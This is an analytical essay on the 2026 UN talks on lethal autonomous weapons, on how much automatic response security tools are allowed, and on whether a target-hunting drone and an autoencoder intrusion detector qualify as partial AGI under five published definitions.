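On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed on the elements of a possible international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states joined the consensus.

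The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript, records the group's Dutch chairman summarising the text at a later meeting. The text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the law of war applies to such weapons, and requires human control and judgement to ensure that they are used lawfully. It also includes measures to reduce risk at each stage of a weapon's life and to keep people accountable. The text isn't binding, and the experts left open whether a later instrument would be binding.

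The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), an earlier draft, would have barred states from acquiring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except in small numbers for training and developing countermeasures. The final wording may differ considerably. Austria complained at the September meeting that a few delegations had secured "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The International Committee of the Red Cross had wanted the elements to go further and proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

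States already disagree about how much control the text requires. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that "control and human judgment" should not mean constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that each state should choose its own forms of control. On such readings, a commander might satisfy the requirement by setting the area, the time and the types of target, then letting the weapon select the individual target.

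The convention's review conference took up the matter in November. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Farge, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, Reuters, 2026). Washington had earlier proposed taking five years to draft non-binding guidelines (WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, 2026). The states compromised on two more years of work. They agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The expert group will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

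These talks are about who controls the use of force, and a weapon does not have to be intelligent to be covered. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) explains that a weapon is autonomous because of what it does, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI.

### What a security tool may do by itself

The owner of a network usually decides what its intrusion detector may do. The table lists the usual responses, roughly in order of how much harm a mistake would cause. The last column describes common practice, and owners can choose differently.

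| Response | If the alarm was false | Common permission |
|---|---|---|
| Alert an analyst | The analyst loses a few minutes | Automatic |
| Block a connection | A customer or a program can't connect | Automatic for well-tested rules |
| Quarantine a file | A program may stop working | Automatic for some files, approval for others |
| Disable a user's account | An employee can't work | Often approval, sometimes automatic at high confidence |
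| Isolate a machine from the network | Everyone who relies on it loses service | Sometimes automatic for laptops, usually approval for important servers |
| Wipe a machine and restore it from a clean copy | Recent data may be lost | Approval |

Administrators of Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, a widely used commercial product, can let it deal with malicious files automatically, require approval every time, or require approval only for files in certain places, such as the operating system's folders. They can also turn automated responses off. A related Microsoft feature can disable an account or cut off a machine during an attack without waiting for an analyst, if there is enough evidence.

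A small change in setup can give Suricata, the free signature-based program used as a baseline for Kitsune, permission to block traffic. Each of its rules begins with an action. If the action is "alert", Suricata reports matching traffic. If someone changes it to "drop" and places the program where the traffic has to pass through it, Suricata blocks the same traffic. The rest of the rule can stay the same, so the program is no better at recognising attacks.

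Owners have good reason to introduce blocking gradually. If each of Kitsune's estimated 43,000 or so daily false positives blocked a connection, the detector would wrongly block one about every two seconds. A guide to intrusion detection and prevention from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes a simulation mode in which some products record what they would have blocked but let the traffic through. Administrators can then correct bad rules before they cut anyone off.

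A simple calculation shows why the same detector might be free to isolate one machine but not another. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the damage that isolation would prevent if it is, and C the cost of isolating the machine for nothing. Isolation is worthwhile on average if

pD > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (C + D)

Whether an owner should let an intrusion detector isolate a machine depends on the cost of mistakes as well as on the detector's accuracy. Suppose that isolating an office laptop by mistake costs $100 and that an intruder on it could do $10,000 of damage. Isolating the laptop is worthwhile if the alarm has more than about a 1% chance of being real. For a hospital's booking server, the figures might be $50,000 and $200,000, which raises the threshold to 20%. If 5% of the detector's alarms are real, the owner should let it isolate the laptop but not the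 server.

Permission still depends on accuracy. In Axelsson's example of a small office, only about 0.2% of alarms were real, too few to justify isolating even the laptop. Operators would let a more accurate detector do more, but it could become more accurate without learning to do anything except detect attacks.

### Autonomy as a design decision

Several frameworks for human control keep a machine's autonomy separate from its ability. One of the best-known, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, has ten levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

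They also applied the levels separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone that follows a vehicle marked by its pilot is highly automated in following the vehicle but has little automation in choosing it. A detector that can only raise alarms may analyse millions of packets without help but cannot act on the result. A single grade for autonomy would hide these differences.

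*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades AI agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs everything, and at the highest, an observer who can only watch or stop the agent. In between, the user may collaborate with the agent, advise it or approve its actions. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose the level separately from the agent's capabilities. For example, a developer could require an autonomous travel-booking agent to ask before every payment without making it worse at finding flights.

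Morris and colleagues grade AGI by performance and generality, and put autonomy on a separate scale. They think greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but that people may still prefer less of it for some tasks. Lazer and colleagues, by contrast, build learning and problem-solving into the top level of their scale, so a machine at that level must be capable by definition. Anyone who uses a grade of autonomy as evidence of intelligence has to check which kind of scale it came from.

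Anduril's Altius drones are a military example of the same design choice. Just Security reports that an Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself and that the company has marketed it as supervised by an operator who can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said an operator had to make the final decision on whether to attack. The drone could therefore operate more autonomously than its operators were letting it. If they stopped requiring approval, it would go from semi-autonomous to autonomous without becoming more intelligent, just as Suricata does when someone changes "alert" to "drop".

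### Why permission is a poor measure of intelligence

A weapon's freedom from human involvement does not measure its intelligence. A simple pressure landmine explodes when something heavy enough presses on it, and it can remain dangerous for decades after the people who laid it have left. It has about as much freedom to act as a weapon can have, and more than most drones.

Automatic guns on warships are a clearer example of target selection than mines, whose victims come to them. The guns track incoming missiles by radar, work out which ones are a threat and can fire without waiting for approval. Navies allow this because people are too slow. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 3 kilometres in 10 seconds. The guns can have wide permission partly because their task is narrow. They need fast and accurate calculation, but only for one kind of problem, and few things around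 them look like an incoming missile.

Tight permission is no better as evidence that a system lacks general ability. Just Security describes plans by the company Scale AI for "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would combine incoming information and propose courses of action to commanders. To do this well, an agent might have to read reports in several languages, compare routes, estimate fuel supplies and guess how an enemy would react. It would need far more breadth than a loitering munition, even if it had no authority to fire anything. (Some developers of general-purpose models also restrict their use in weapons, which limits what the models may do without making them less capable.)

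Tight restrictions on a system also don't show that it has hidden abilities. An owner may restrict a system because it is powerful enough to be dangerous or because it keeps making mistakes. If a company allows its detector only to raise alarms, the most likely reason is that too many of them are false.

### When autonomy would be evidence

Autonomy can still be evidence of intelligence if a system uses it well in difficult surroundings. A machine that acts without supervision must itself handle the cases its designers did not expect. There may be few such cases on an empty test range, but there could be hundreds in a town, and they would differ in ways no one could list beforehand.

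The law of war makes particularly broad demands. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who is surrendering or out of the fight because of wounds. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, told WGCU that current technology does not understand "contextual signals" as a person does, which creates a high risk of attacking the wrong people. A soldier might surrender by raising his hands, waving a shirt or walking slowly out of a building with his rifle above his head. A detector could learn some of these gestures from pictures, but a person can also recognise a new one by working out what the soldier is trying to do.

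Attackers must also avoid civilian harm that is out of proportion to the military gain. To judge an attack on a bridge, somebody has to know who crosses it, what other routes they have and how much the enemy depends on it. If a weapon reliably made such judgements by itself, in towns its developers had never studied, it would be doing several different kinds of reasoning, which would be decent evidence of some general intelligence.

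The strength of that evidence depends on how likely a narrow system would be to produce the same record. In the odds form of Bayes' theorem,

odds after = odds before × P(record | broad) / P(record | narrow)

Here, a system is "broad" if it has some general ability and "narrow" if it has none. Suppose an observer gives a system a 1% chance of being broad before seeing the record. This figure and the others are invented.

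| Good record in | P(record given broad) | P(record given narrow) | Ratio | Chance of being broad afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, against missiles | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.1% |
| Unfamiliar towns | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.2% |

The record at sea barely changes the probability of general ability, because a narrow system would probably have done equally well. The record in unfamiliar towns makes general ability about nine times as likely as before, but it is still improbable because the observer's initial estimate was so low.

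Driverless cars are a reason not to set the ratio too high. Waymo's cars handle unpredictable streets without a driver, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel still rated them much lower for generality than for autonomy. Waymo's engineers made the problem easier by choosing where the cars operate and mapping the streets. A weapon could likewise have a good record because its commanders kept it away from hard cases.

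The record would also have to be long, because a short run of successes is weak evidence, as with the perfect hits in Ukraine. If a weapon completed 300 missions without attacking the wrong target, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% per mission. The result would also apply only to similar missions, so flights over empty snow would reveal little about how the weapon would behave in a market.

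No combat drone seems to have a public record of this kind, and outsiders often can't tell whether a drone acted alone. Just Security recounts a dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone used in Libya. A 2021 United Nations report said that these drones had attacked retreating forces without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that they were fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputed this, saying that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's strikes. Even if the analysts were right, the report would show only that someone had let the drone choose its targets, not how often it chose correctly.

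## How drones and intrusion detectors score under definitions of general intelligence

Published definitions of general intelligence offer a more direct test than permission does. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for AI that could work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to think. The Swedish drone handles one phase of one kind of operation. It can search a test range for vehicles and attack one, but it can't plan a supply route, interview a prisoner or write a report on the attack.

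Five later definitions allow a closer comparison. None includes a grade for a combat drone or an intrusion detector, so their grades below are estimates based on each definition's wording and public descriptions of the systems. The drone is the one from the Swedish test, which uses a small object detector and hand-written rules. The intrusion detector is a frozen autoencoder like Kitsune, which has learned one network's normal traffic and flags any traffic it reconstructs poorly.

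### Performance and generality

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade AI systems by performance and generality. Performance has five levels above "no AI", but generality has only two classes: narrow systems, which handle a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks", and general systems, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The table shows some of their examples from 2023.

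| Performance | Compared with people | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
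| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold | None yet |

Both the drone and the detector are narrow by this definition. To show that a system is not AGI at a given level, Morris and colleagues require only several tasks that people can typically do but the system can't do adequately. Neither the drone nor the detector can summarise a letter, add up a bill or explain a joke. These are mental tasks, so physical limitations don't explain the failures.

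The two systems' performance is harder to estimate. Scaleout has not published how many vehicles its detector misses, and nobody has compared the drone with skilled pilots on the same range. Kitsune processes traffic much faster than an analyst could, but the analyst is better at judging whether an alarm matters. Either system might be anywhere from "emerging" to "expert" at its own task.

A higher performance level would not make drones or intrusion detectors general. AlphaFold predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists, but Morris and colleagues still class it as narrow. They also think a car that could drive itself anywhere without human help would probably be "Superhuman Narrow AI". A drone that never missed a target would belong in the same class.

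The closest category to partial AGI in this scheme is "Emerging AGI", which covers systems with broad ability but weak performance. It includes the chatbots of 2023, which could attempt most kinds of mental task but did many of them badly. The drone has roughly the opposite profile, with strong performance on a narrow range of tasks.

However, the table has only two classes of generality, so it has no place for a system with only a little breadth. The drone's classification is partly a result of that design, and a scale with more steps is a fairer test of whether the drone has any generality.

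Most of the definitions that Morris and colleagues review leave out autonomy. OpenAI's charter is an exception, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The drone is arguably highly autonomous while it is in the air, but it falls far short of the definition's other requirement because hunting for vehicles is a tiny share of the work people are paid to do.

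### Separate grades for four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems on four properties, each on a six-level scale from 0 to 5: generality, autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings), and goal complexity (how complicated a goal it can pursue). The first three rows below are their grades, and the last two are estimates.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
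|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Swedish drone (estimate) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Autoencoder detector (estimate) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The drone gets 4 for autonomy because it can do the whole task by itself in certain circumstances, while a person watches for problems. A stricter grader might give it 3 because people made the critical decisions when they drew the map and set the target values. The detector gets 1 because it scores traffic by itself but people do everything else.

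Efficacy depends on how much a system can change and on where it acts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the highest grades to systems that act directly on the physical world, where mistakes can be impossible to undo. A drone that blows up a vehicle makes a lasting physical change, so a 4 seems right. The detector affects the world only if an analyst acts on its alarm. ChatGPT-3.5 got a 2 for influencing the world through its readers, and by the same reasoning the detector gets a 2, or a 0 if an alarm counts as mere observation.

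Goal complexity is the hardest to grade. The drone gets a 2 here because Scaleout's engineers broke the mission into steps (search, rank, chase and drop the explosive) and the drone only carries them out in order. It would earn a 3 if it broke the goal into parts itself. The 2 may be a little harsh, since Waymo's cars got a 4 and Waymo's engineers presumably did a lot of the same work for them. The detector gets a 1 because it pursues a single fixed aim in the most direct way possible. Someone who doubts that computing an error score is a goal would give it a 0, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't count a system with no goal as an agent.

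On generality, both systems get a 1, the grade for mastering a single task. A 2 is for mastering a set of closely related tasks, such as several board games. Waymo's cars got a 2 because driving involves several related tasks, and a generous grader could give the drone a 2 for flying, recognising targets and chasing them. A 3 would require different kinds of thinking, such as language, logic and creative work, and neither system comes close to that. Even a 1 is generous for the detector, since similar detectors often fail at the same task on another network.

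Combining the four grades into one number would be a mistake, because the overall score could make an autonomous system look more intelligent than it is. The drone averages 2.75 and ChatGPT-3.5 averages 2.5, but the drone leads because of its autonomy and its explosive. The geometric mean, which Chojecki uses in his index because it penalises uneven scores, reverses the order, giving the drone about 2.38 and the chatbot about 2.45. Neither result means much, because the grades are ranks, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 3 to 4.

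### A percentage score for general intelligence

Only one of the five definitions, from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), comes with a percentage. The paper defines AGI as AI with at least the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by giving people many different mental tests and finding which scores tend to rise and fall together.

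Each ability is worth 10%, and a score of 100% would mean AGI. The table gives the published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), and deliberately generous estimates for the drone and the detector.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Drone (estimate) | Detector (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
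| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total (%)** | **27** | **57** | **9** | **2** |

The drone's 5 points for visual processing are full marks for perception (4 points) and scanning a scene (1 point), but it would struggle to earn them. The perception tests include describing a picture in words and noticing what is missing from an object, and GPT-5 got only half the perception marks. An object detector that recognises three types of military vehicle could not name the everyday objects in the simplest tests. The drone's other points are for reacting quickly, searching a scene quickly and keeping track of where it is. The intrusion detector gets 2 points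 for reacting and comparing numbers quickly. A strict examiner would probably give both systems 0, because they can't follow the instructions for any of the tests.

Even full marks for a whole ability would add little to the drone's score. Visual processing, for example, contributes at most 10%, and to earn all of it the drone would also have to draw diagrams, make short videos and solve mazes.

Flying earns the drone nothing because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills to measure the mind and not the body. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they dropped six physical or sensory abilities from the sixteen in the underlying theory. Even if all six were restored, all sixteen were weighted equally and the drone got full marks for both vision and movement, it would score only 2 out of 16, or 12.5%, so the missing motor skills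 don't explain its low score.

A more complete test would probably lower a drone's score, because each added ability reduces the share that vision can contribute. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes another list of mental abilities, criticises existing efforts for failing to cover the full breadth of human cognition.

The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are dated. The definition's official website still listed only those two models in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, took its figures from the 2025 table. Newer models would very likely score above 57%, but that would not change the drone's estimate.

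Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against relying on the total and recommend reporting the scores for all ten abilities. A system could score 90% overall but 0% for storing memories, and it would then forget everything it learned from one day to the next. Reporting the separate scores weakens the case for the drone, because a profile with seven zeros looks less like a weak general intelligence than a total of 9% does.

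The same paper defines "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, as AI that can plan and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage attacks on targets such as power grids. It says that such AI could arrive before or after AGI, so an AI system could be a serious military threat without being general. A detector that only raises alarms also falls far short of the definition of Cyberwarfare AI.

### Adding up performance in every environment

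Shane Legg, who is also one of the DeepMind team behind *Levels of AGI*, and Marcus Hutter took a more mathematical approach in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and measure it with a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions |
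| μ | An environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward |
| E | The set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with total reward limited to 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, a measure of how complex it is |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
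| Σ | An instruction to add up the results |
| Υ(π) | The agent's intelligence |

Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, because there are infinitely many environments and no program can compute K for all of them. Hutter also described AIXI, an ideal agent that would do as well as possible across all these environments, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that no computer could run it. The formula is still useful for thinking about what breadth contributes to intelligence.

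Suppose there are only four environments, whose shortest programs are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The fixed response in the table always takes the same action and earns a small reward by luck. The specialist is excellent in environment D and does no better than the fixed response elsewhere. The generalist is fairly good in all four.

| Environment | Weight | Fixed response | Specialist | Generalist |
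|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| D | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.1** | **0.2** | **0.6** |

The specialist's total is 7/8 × 0.1 + 1/8 × 0.9 = 0.0875 + 0.1125 = 0.2. That is a third of the generalist's total, even though the specialist easily beats the generalist in environment D.

The drone and the detector are specialists of this kind, so more practice at their own tasks would hardly raise their scores. If the specialist became perfect in environment D, its total would rise only from 0.2 to 0.2125. If it instead improved from 0.1 to 0.2 in each of the other three environments, still a poor score, its total would rise to 0.2875.

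With realistic weights, the gap would be far wider. Simulating a snowy landscape with fog, vehicles and a drone flying through it takes a long program. Even if the shortest such program were only 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 typed characters, the landscape's weight would be 2^(−1000), which has 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. The drone's success there would add practically nothing to its score.

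The drone's low score reflects a weakness of the formula as much as of the drone. A nurse's skill on a hospital ward would count for just as little, because nearly all of anyone's score comes from extremely simple environments. A program that was good at tiny puzzles and useless at everything else could score very well. The formula is therefore little help in judging which systems are useful or dangerous, but it does capture the idea that a single skill, however good, is a small part of general intelligence.

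### Efficiency in learning new skills

Chollet rejects performance as the thing to measure. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it started with. A simplified version of his formula is:

intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill reached × difficulty of generalisation) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Difficulty of generalisation is how much the test situations differ from those the system practised on. A system scores well if it becomes highly skilled in such unfamiliar situations with little built-in knowledge or experience.

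Suppose two learners become equally good at recognising a new vehicle, as measured by the same test. Each has built-in knowledge worth 100 units, and each practice picture counts as one unit of experience. One learner needed 10 pictures and the other 1,000. This measure of intelligence divides the first learner's skill by 110 and the second's by 1,100, so the first scores ten times as high.

The drone scores zero while flying because its model is frozen and it acquires no new skills. The same is true of the detector after training. Both use skills that an earlier process produced, which makes that process the better candidate for intelligence.

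The training program for the drone's object detector has some breadth, because it can learn to find radar vehicles, cats or tumours if people supply labelled pictures. Judging this program may be the most favourable way to apply any of the five definitions to the drone. But the program only learns to put labelled boxes on pictures, and it usually needs many examples, whereas a soldier might learn to recognise a new enemy vehicle from one photograph and a short description.

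Kitsune's training is more impressive in one way, because it needs no labels to learn a new network's normal traffic. However, it needs around a million packets, and it learns another version of the same skill each time. Under Chollet's measure, Kitsune would get some credit for adapting to a network its makers had not seen, but only a little, because the new traffic has to resemble the traffic it trained on.

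Chollet also designed a test of this idea, a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set of puzzles that people find easy. That score is weak evidence of how newer models would do. The drone's object detector could not attempt any of these puzzles, because it is built to find vehicles in images.

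### Whether a low score makes a system partly general

The drone and the detector score near the bottom under all five definitions, but only DeepMind's scheme excludes them from general intelligence. The best argument for calling them partial AGI starts from the fact that the other four do not.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score and sets no threshold for general intelligence. The scale used by Hendrycks and colleagues runs continuously from 0% to 100%. It seems natural to describe GPT-5, at 57%, as partway to AGI, and a system at 9% would then also be partway, only less far along. Nobody has found a point on the scale where general intelligence begins, so any cut-off between 9% and 57% would look arbitrary. The specialist in the example also scored twice as much as the fixed response by doing something difficult. On this view, a drone with a single skill has some general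 intelligence, just as a town with a single bus route has some public transport.

But even the fixed response, which takes the same action every time, scored 0.1, half as much as the highly skilled specialist. If any score above zero makes a system partial AGI, then a machine that ignores its surroundings is partial AGI too. A pocket calculator could probably score 1% on the ten abilities by doing sums quickly, yet Morris and colleagues list calculator software as an example of non-AI.

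A defender could reply by subtracting the score a fixed response would get. The specialist would then score 0.1 and the fixed response 0, which seems more sensible. But a thermostat keeps a room warm better than a heater that is always on or always off, so it would also score above zero, as would Harpy, with its list of radar signals.

To exclude the thermostat, the defender must require a minimum breadth. Chojecki's index measures breadth as the share of task families, such as coding or research, in which a system's average quality reaches a set threshold. If each of the four environments is a family and the threshold is 0.5, the generalist covers 100% of them, the specialist 25% and the fixed response none. But if there were a hundred families and one were keeping a room warm, the specialist and the thermostat would each cover 1%, so any minimum breadth low enough to include the drone would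 also include the thermostat.

Recognising a vehicle in fog is much harder than measuring a temperature, which is a good reason to think the drone is a more impressive machine. But doing a harder task shows more skill, and that doesn't make up for a lack of breadth. If it did, Deep Blue would have been partial AGI in 1997, as would every other program that does one hard thing well.

The argument from degrees therefore works only in a weak sense. It shows that the drone's general intelligence need not be exactly zero, and it allows someone to say "partial AGI" without saying anything false. Someone who has memorised one French sentence also knows a little French, but an employer who saw "partial French" on her CV would expect a good deal more. (Someone could also defend the label by treating the drone's abilities as a component or a forerunner of general intelligence, which does not depend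 on its score.)

### The choice of tasks

Both sides of that argument assume they know which tasks count. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, objects that nobody can say whether a system is general without specifying a set of tasks, how often each comes up, how to measure performance, and how much time, data and computing power the system may use. Without these, he argues, a claim about AGI is undefined rather than false.

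His basic measure of generality is an average:

generality = average performance over tasks drawn at random from the chosen mix

In the four-environment example, let w be the share of the mix that consists of the specialist's own task. The specialist's average score is then 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w), or 0.1 + 0.8w, which is 0.2 at w = 1/8 and 0.5 at w = 1/2. The generalist averages 0.6 whatever the mix. If w is above 0.625, the specialist scores as more general than the generalist.

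The drone could gain in the same way. If the tasks were to find a radar vehicle in snow, in rain, at dusk, from 50 metres up and from 200 metres up, a well-trained drone might do well at all of them and look like a generalist. A person would look narrow if the tasks were to multiply large numbers and to check a million packets an hour for unusual timing. Majumdar argues that people are themselves adapted to a limited range of tasks, so "human-level" compares a system with one species and does not describe generality.

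Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. The "no free lunch" theorems in learning theory show, roughly, that if every possible task counts equally, no learning method does better on average than any other. A system can therefore be general only if some tasks count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, but they measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, which depends on the programming language. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that an unlucky choice of language can change the scores so much that they consider the measure entirely subjective. *Levels of AGI* also leaves open which tasks a general system must be able to do, and how many.

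The objection does rule out claiming that the drone lacks generality in an absolute sense, because generality has no absolute sense. The evidence can still support the narrower claim that the drone and the detector are not general across the ordinary range of human mental tasks. People usually have that range in mind when they talk about AGI, so the narrower claim is enough to answer "no" to the question most of them are asking.

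The narrower "no" is also fairly secure, because the five definitions use very different tasks, from writing and arithmetic to abstract environments, and the two systems do badly on all of them. Definitions don't always agree like this. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current generative models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. A performance-based definition supported the claim, three other kinds of definition did not, and a fourth gave no clear answer. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so another reviewer might reach different results, but there is at least a real dispute about those models. The drone fails even the performance-based definition, because it does not outperform an educated adult on many mental tasks.

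It also takes less evidence to show that a system is not general than to show that it is. Majumdar argues that no computer program could reliably certify every general system as general, even for a fixed set of tasks. But to show that a system is not general over a set of tasks, an examiner only has to find enough tasks in the set that it fails, which takes a few minutes with the drone.

A drone whose model is frozen would not satisfy Majumdar's definition either, even if every task on the list were about finding vehicles. Besides breadth, he requires a general system to improve with experience and to apply what it learns on one task to another, and the drone does neither in flight.

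Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status as AGI. This matters most for systems near the threshold, and the drone is far below it. Doubling the weight of vehicle-hunting, from 1/8 to 1/4, would raise the drone's score from 0.2 to 0.3, still only half the generalist's. The drone would match the generalist only if vehicle-hunting made up five-eighths of the mix, and a test of general intelligence weighted that way would seem designed for the drone.

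## Whether a component or a forerunner of general intelligence counts as a partial form of it

The low scores leave open the other two senses of "partial AGI", a component of general intelligence and a forerunner of it.

### The component argument

A general intelligence must take in information, plan, control its actions and notice unexpected events. The Swedish drone recognises vehicles and steers towards them, and an anomaly detector notices unusual traffic. According to the component argument, these systems are partial AGI because they have some of the necessary parts.

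The argument depends on describing the components loosely. People blind from birth are generally intelligent, and the chatbots of 2023 could attempt a wide range of tasks without a camera. A general intelligence therefore needs some way to take in information, which even a security camera has, but it doesn't need to spot radar vehicles in fog.

A part that works in one system may also be useless in another, as a bicycle wheel would be on an airliner. A general system that used vision would have to recognise thousands of kinds of object, including some nobody had labelled for it, so its designers might have no use for a detector trained on three types of vehicle.

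### NATO's design for a cyber-defence agent

A NATO research group has listed the parts that a much more capable security system, the Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA), would need. Scientists from 11 countries worked on the design between 2016 and 2019, according to *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware* (2019). AICA would run on the computers of a vehicle, ship or drone and fight malware there, even if jamming had cut off all human help.

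*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (Theron, Kott and colleagues, 2018) gives the agent five main functions. The last column compares them with Kitsune, the autoencoder-based detector.

| Function | What the agent would do | What Kitsune does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and world state identification | Collect data on its surroundings and itself, and recognise a problem | Scores packets and flags unusual ones, but doesn't monitor itself |
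| Planning and action selection | Draft possible responses and choose one that suits its goals | Nothing |
| Collaboration and negotiation | Exchange information with other agents or a command centre and agree on a response | Nothing |
| Action execution | Carry out the plan, check whether it worked and adjust it | Nothing |
| Learning and knowledge improvement | Use the results of its own actions to improve | Nothing after its initial training |

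The five functions contain eleven smaller ones. Kitsune performs two of them, sensing and problem recognition. A detector that can also block traffic performs a third.

Theron and colleagues give an example of how the learning function would work. An agent checks its files, finds an unexpected one, deletes it and confirms that it is gone. The agent then observes traffic to the enemy's command server, so the infection is still active. The episode earns a reward of 0.09, presumably a low one, from which the agent could learn that deleting the file wasn't enough. Kitsune takes no action against attacks, so it has no such results to learn from.

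However, counting functions is a poor way to measure intelligence. A thermostat measures the temperature, detects that the room is too cold, turns on the heating, checks the effect and adjusts. On a generous reading, it performs five of the eleven functions, more than Kitsune does. Theron and colleagues wanted an "all-encompassing" structure, so they based their design on a standard textbook model of an agent, and a structure that broad will partly fit many simple machines.

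Even a complete AICA might not be general, since all five functions could serve the single task of defending a vehicle's computers. An ordinary detector could be a component of such an agent. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) discusses intrusion detection as one way for the agent to obtain data. But *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes detection accuracy and reliable autonomous response as "orthogonal properties", meaning that a system can have either without the other.

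### What AI could not yet support in 2018

Alexander Kott, the US Army scientist who chaired the NATO group, thought the missing parts were very hard to build. In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (2018), he wrote that supporting an agent that could operate intelligently in surroundings as complex as a real battlefield was "beyond the current state of AI". The agent would have to learn within moments from a few observations, some of them mistaken or planted by the enemy. In a large city it might face a million connected devices per square kilometre, and it would have to run on a small computer with little power.

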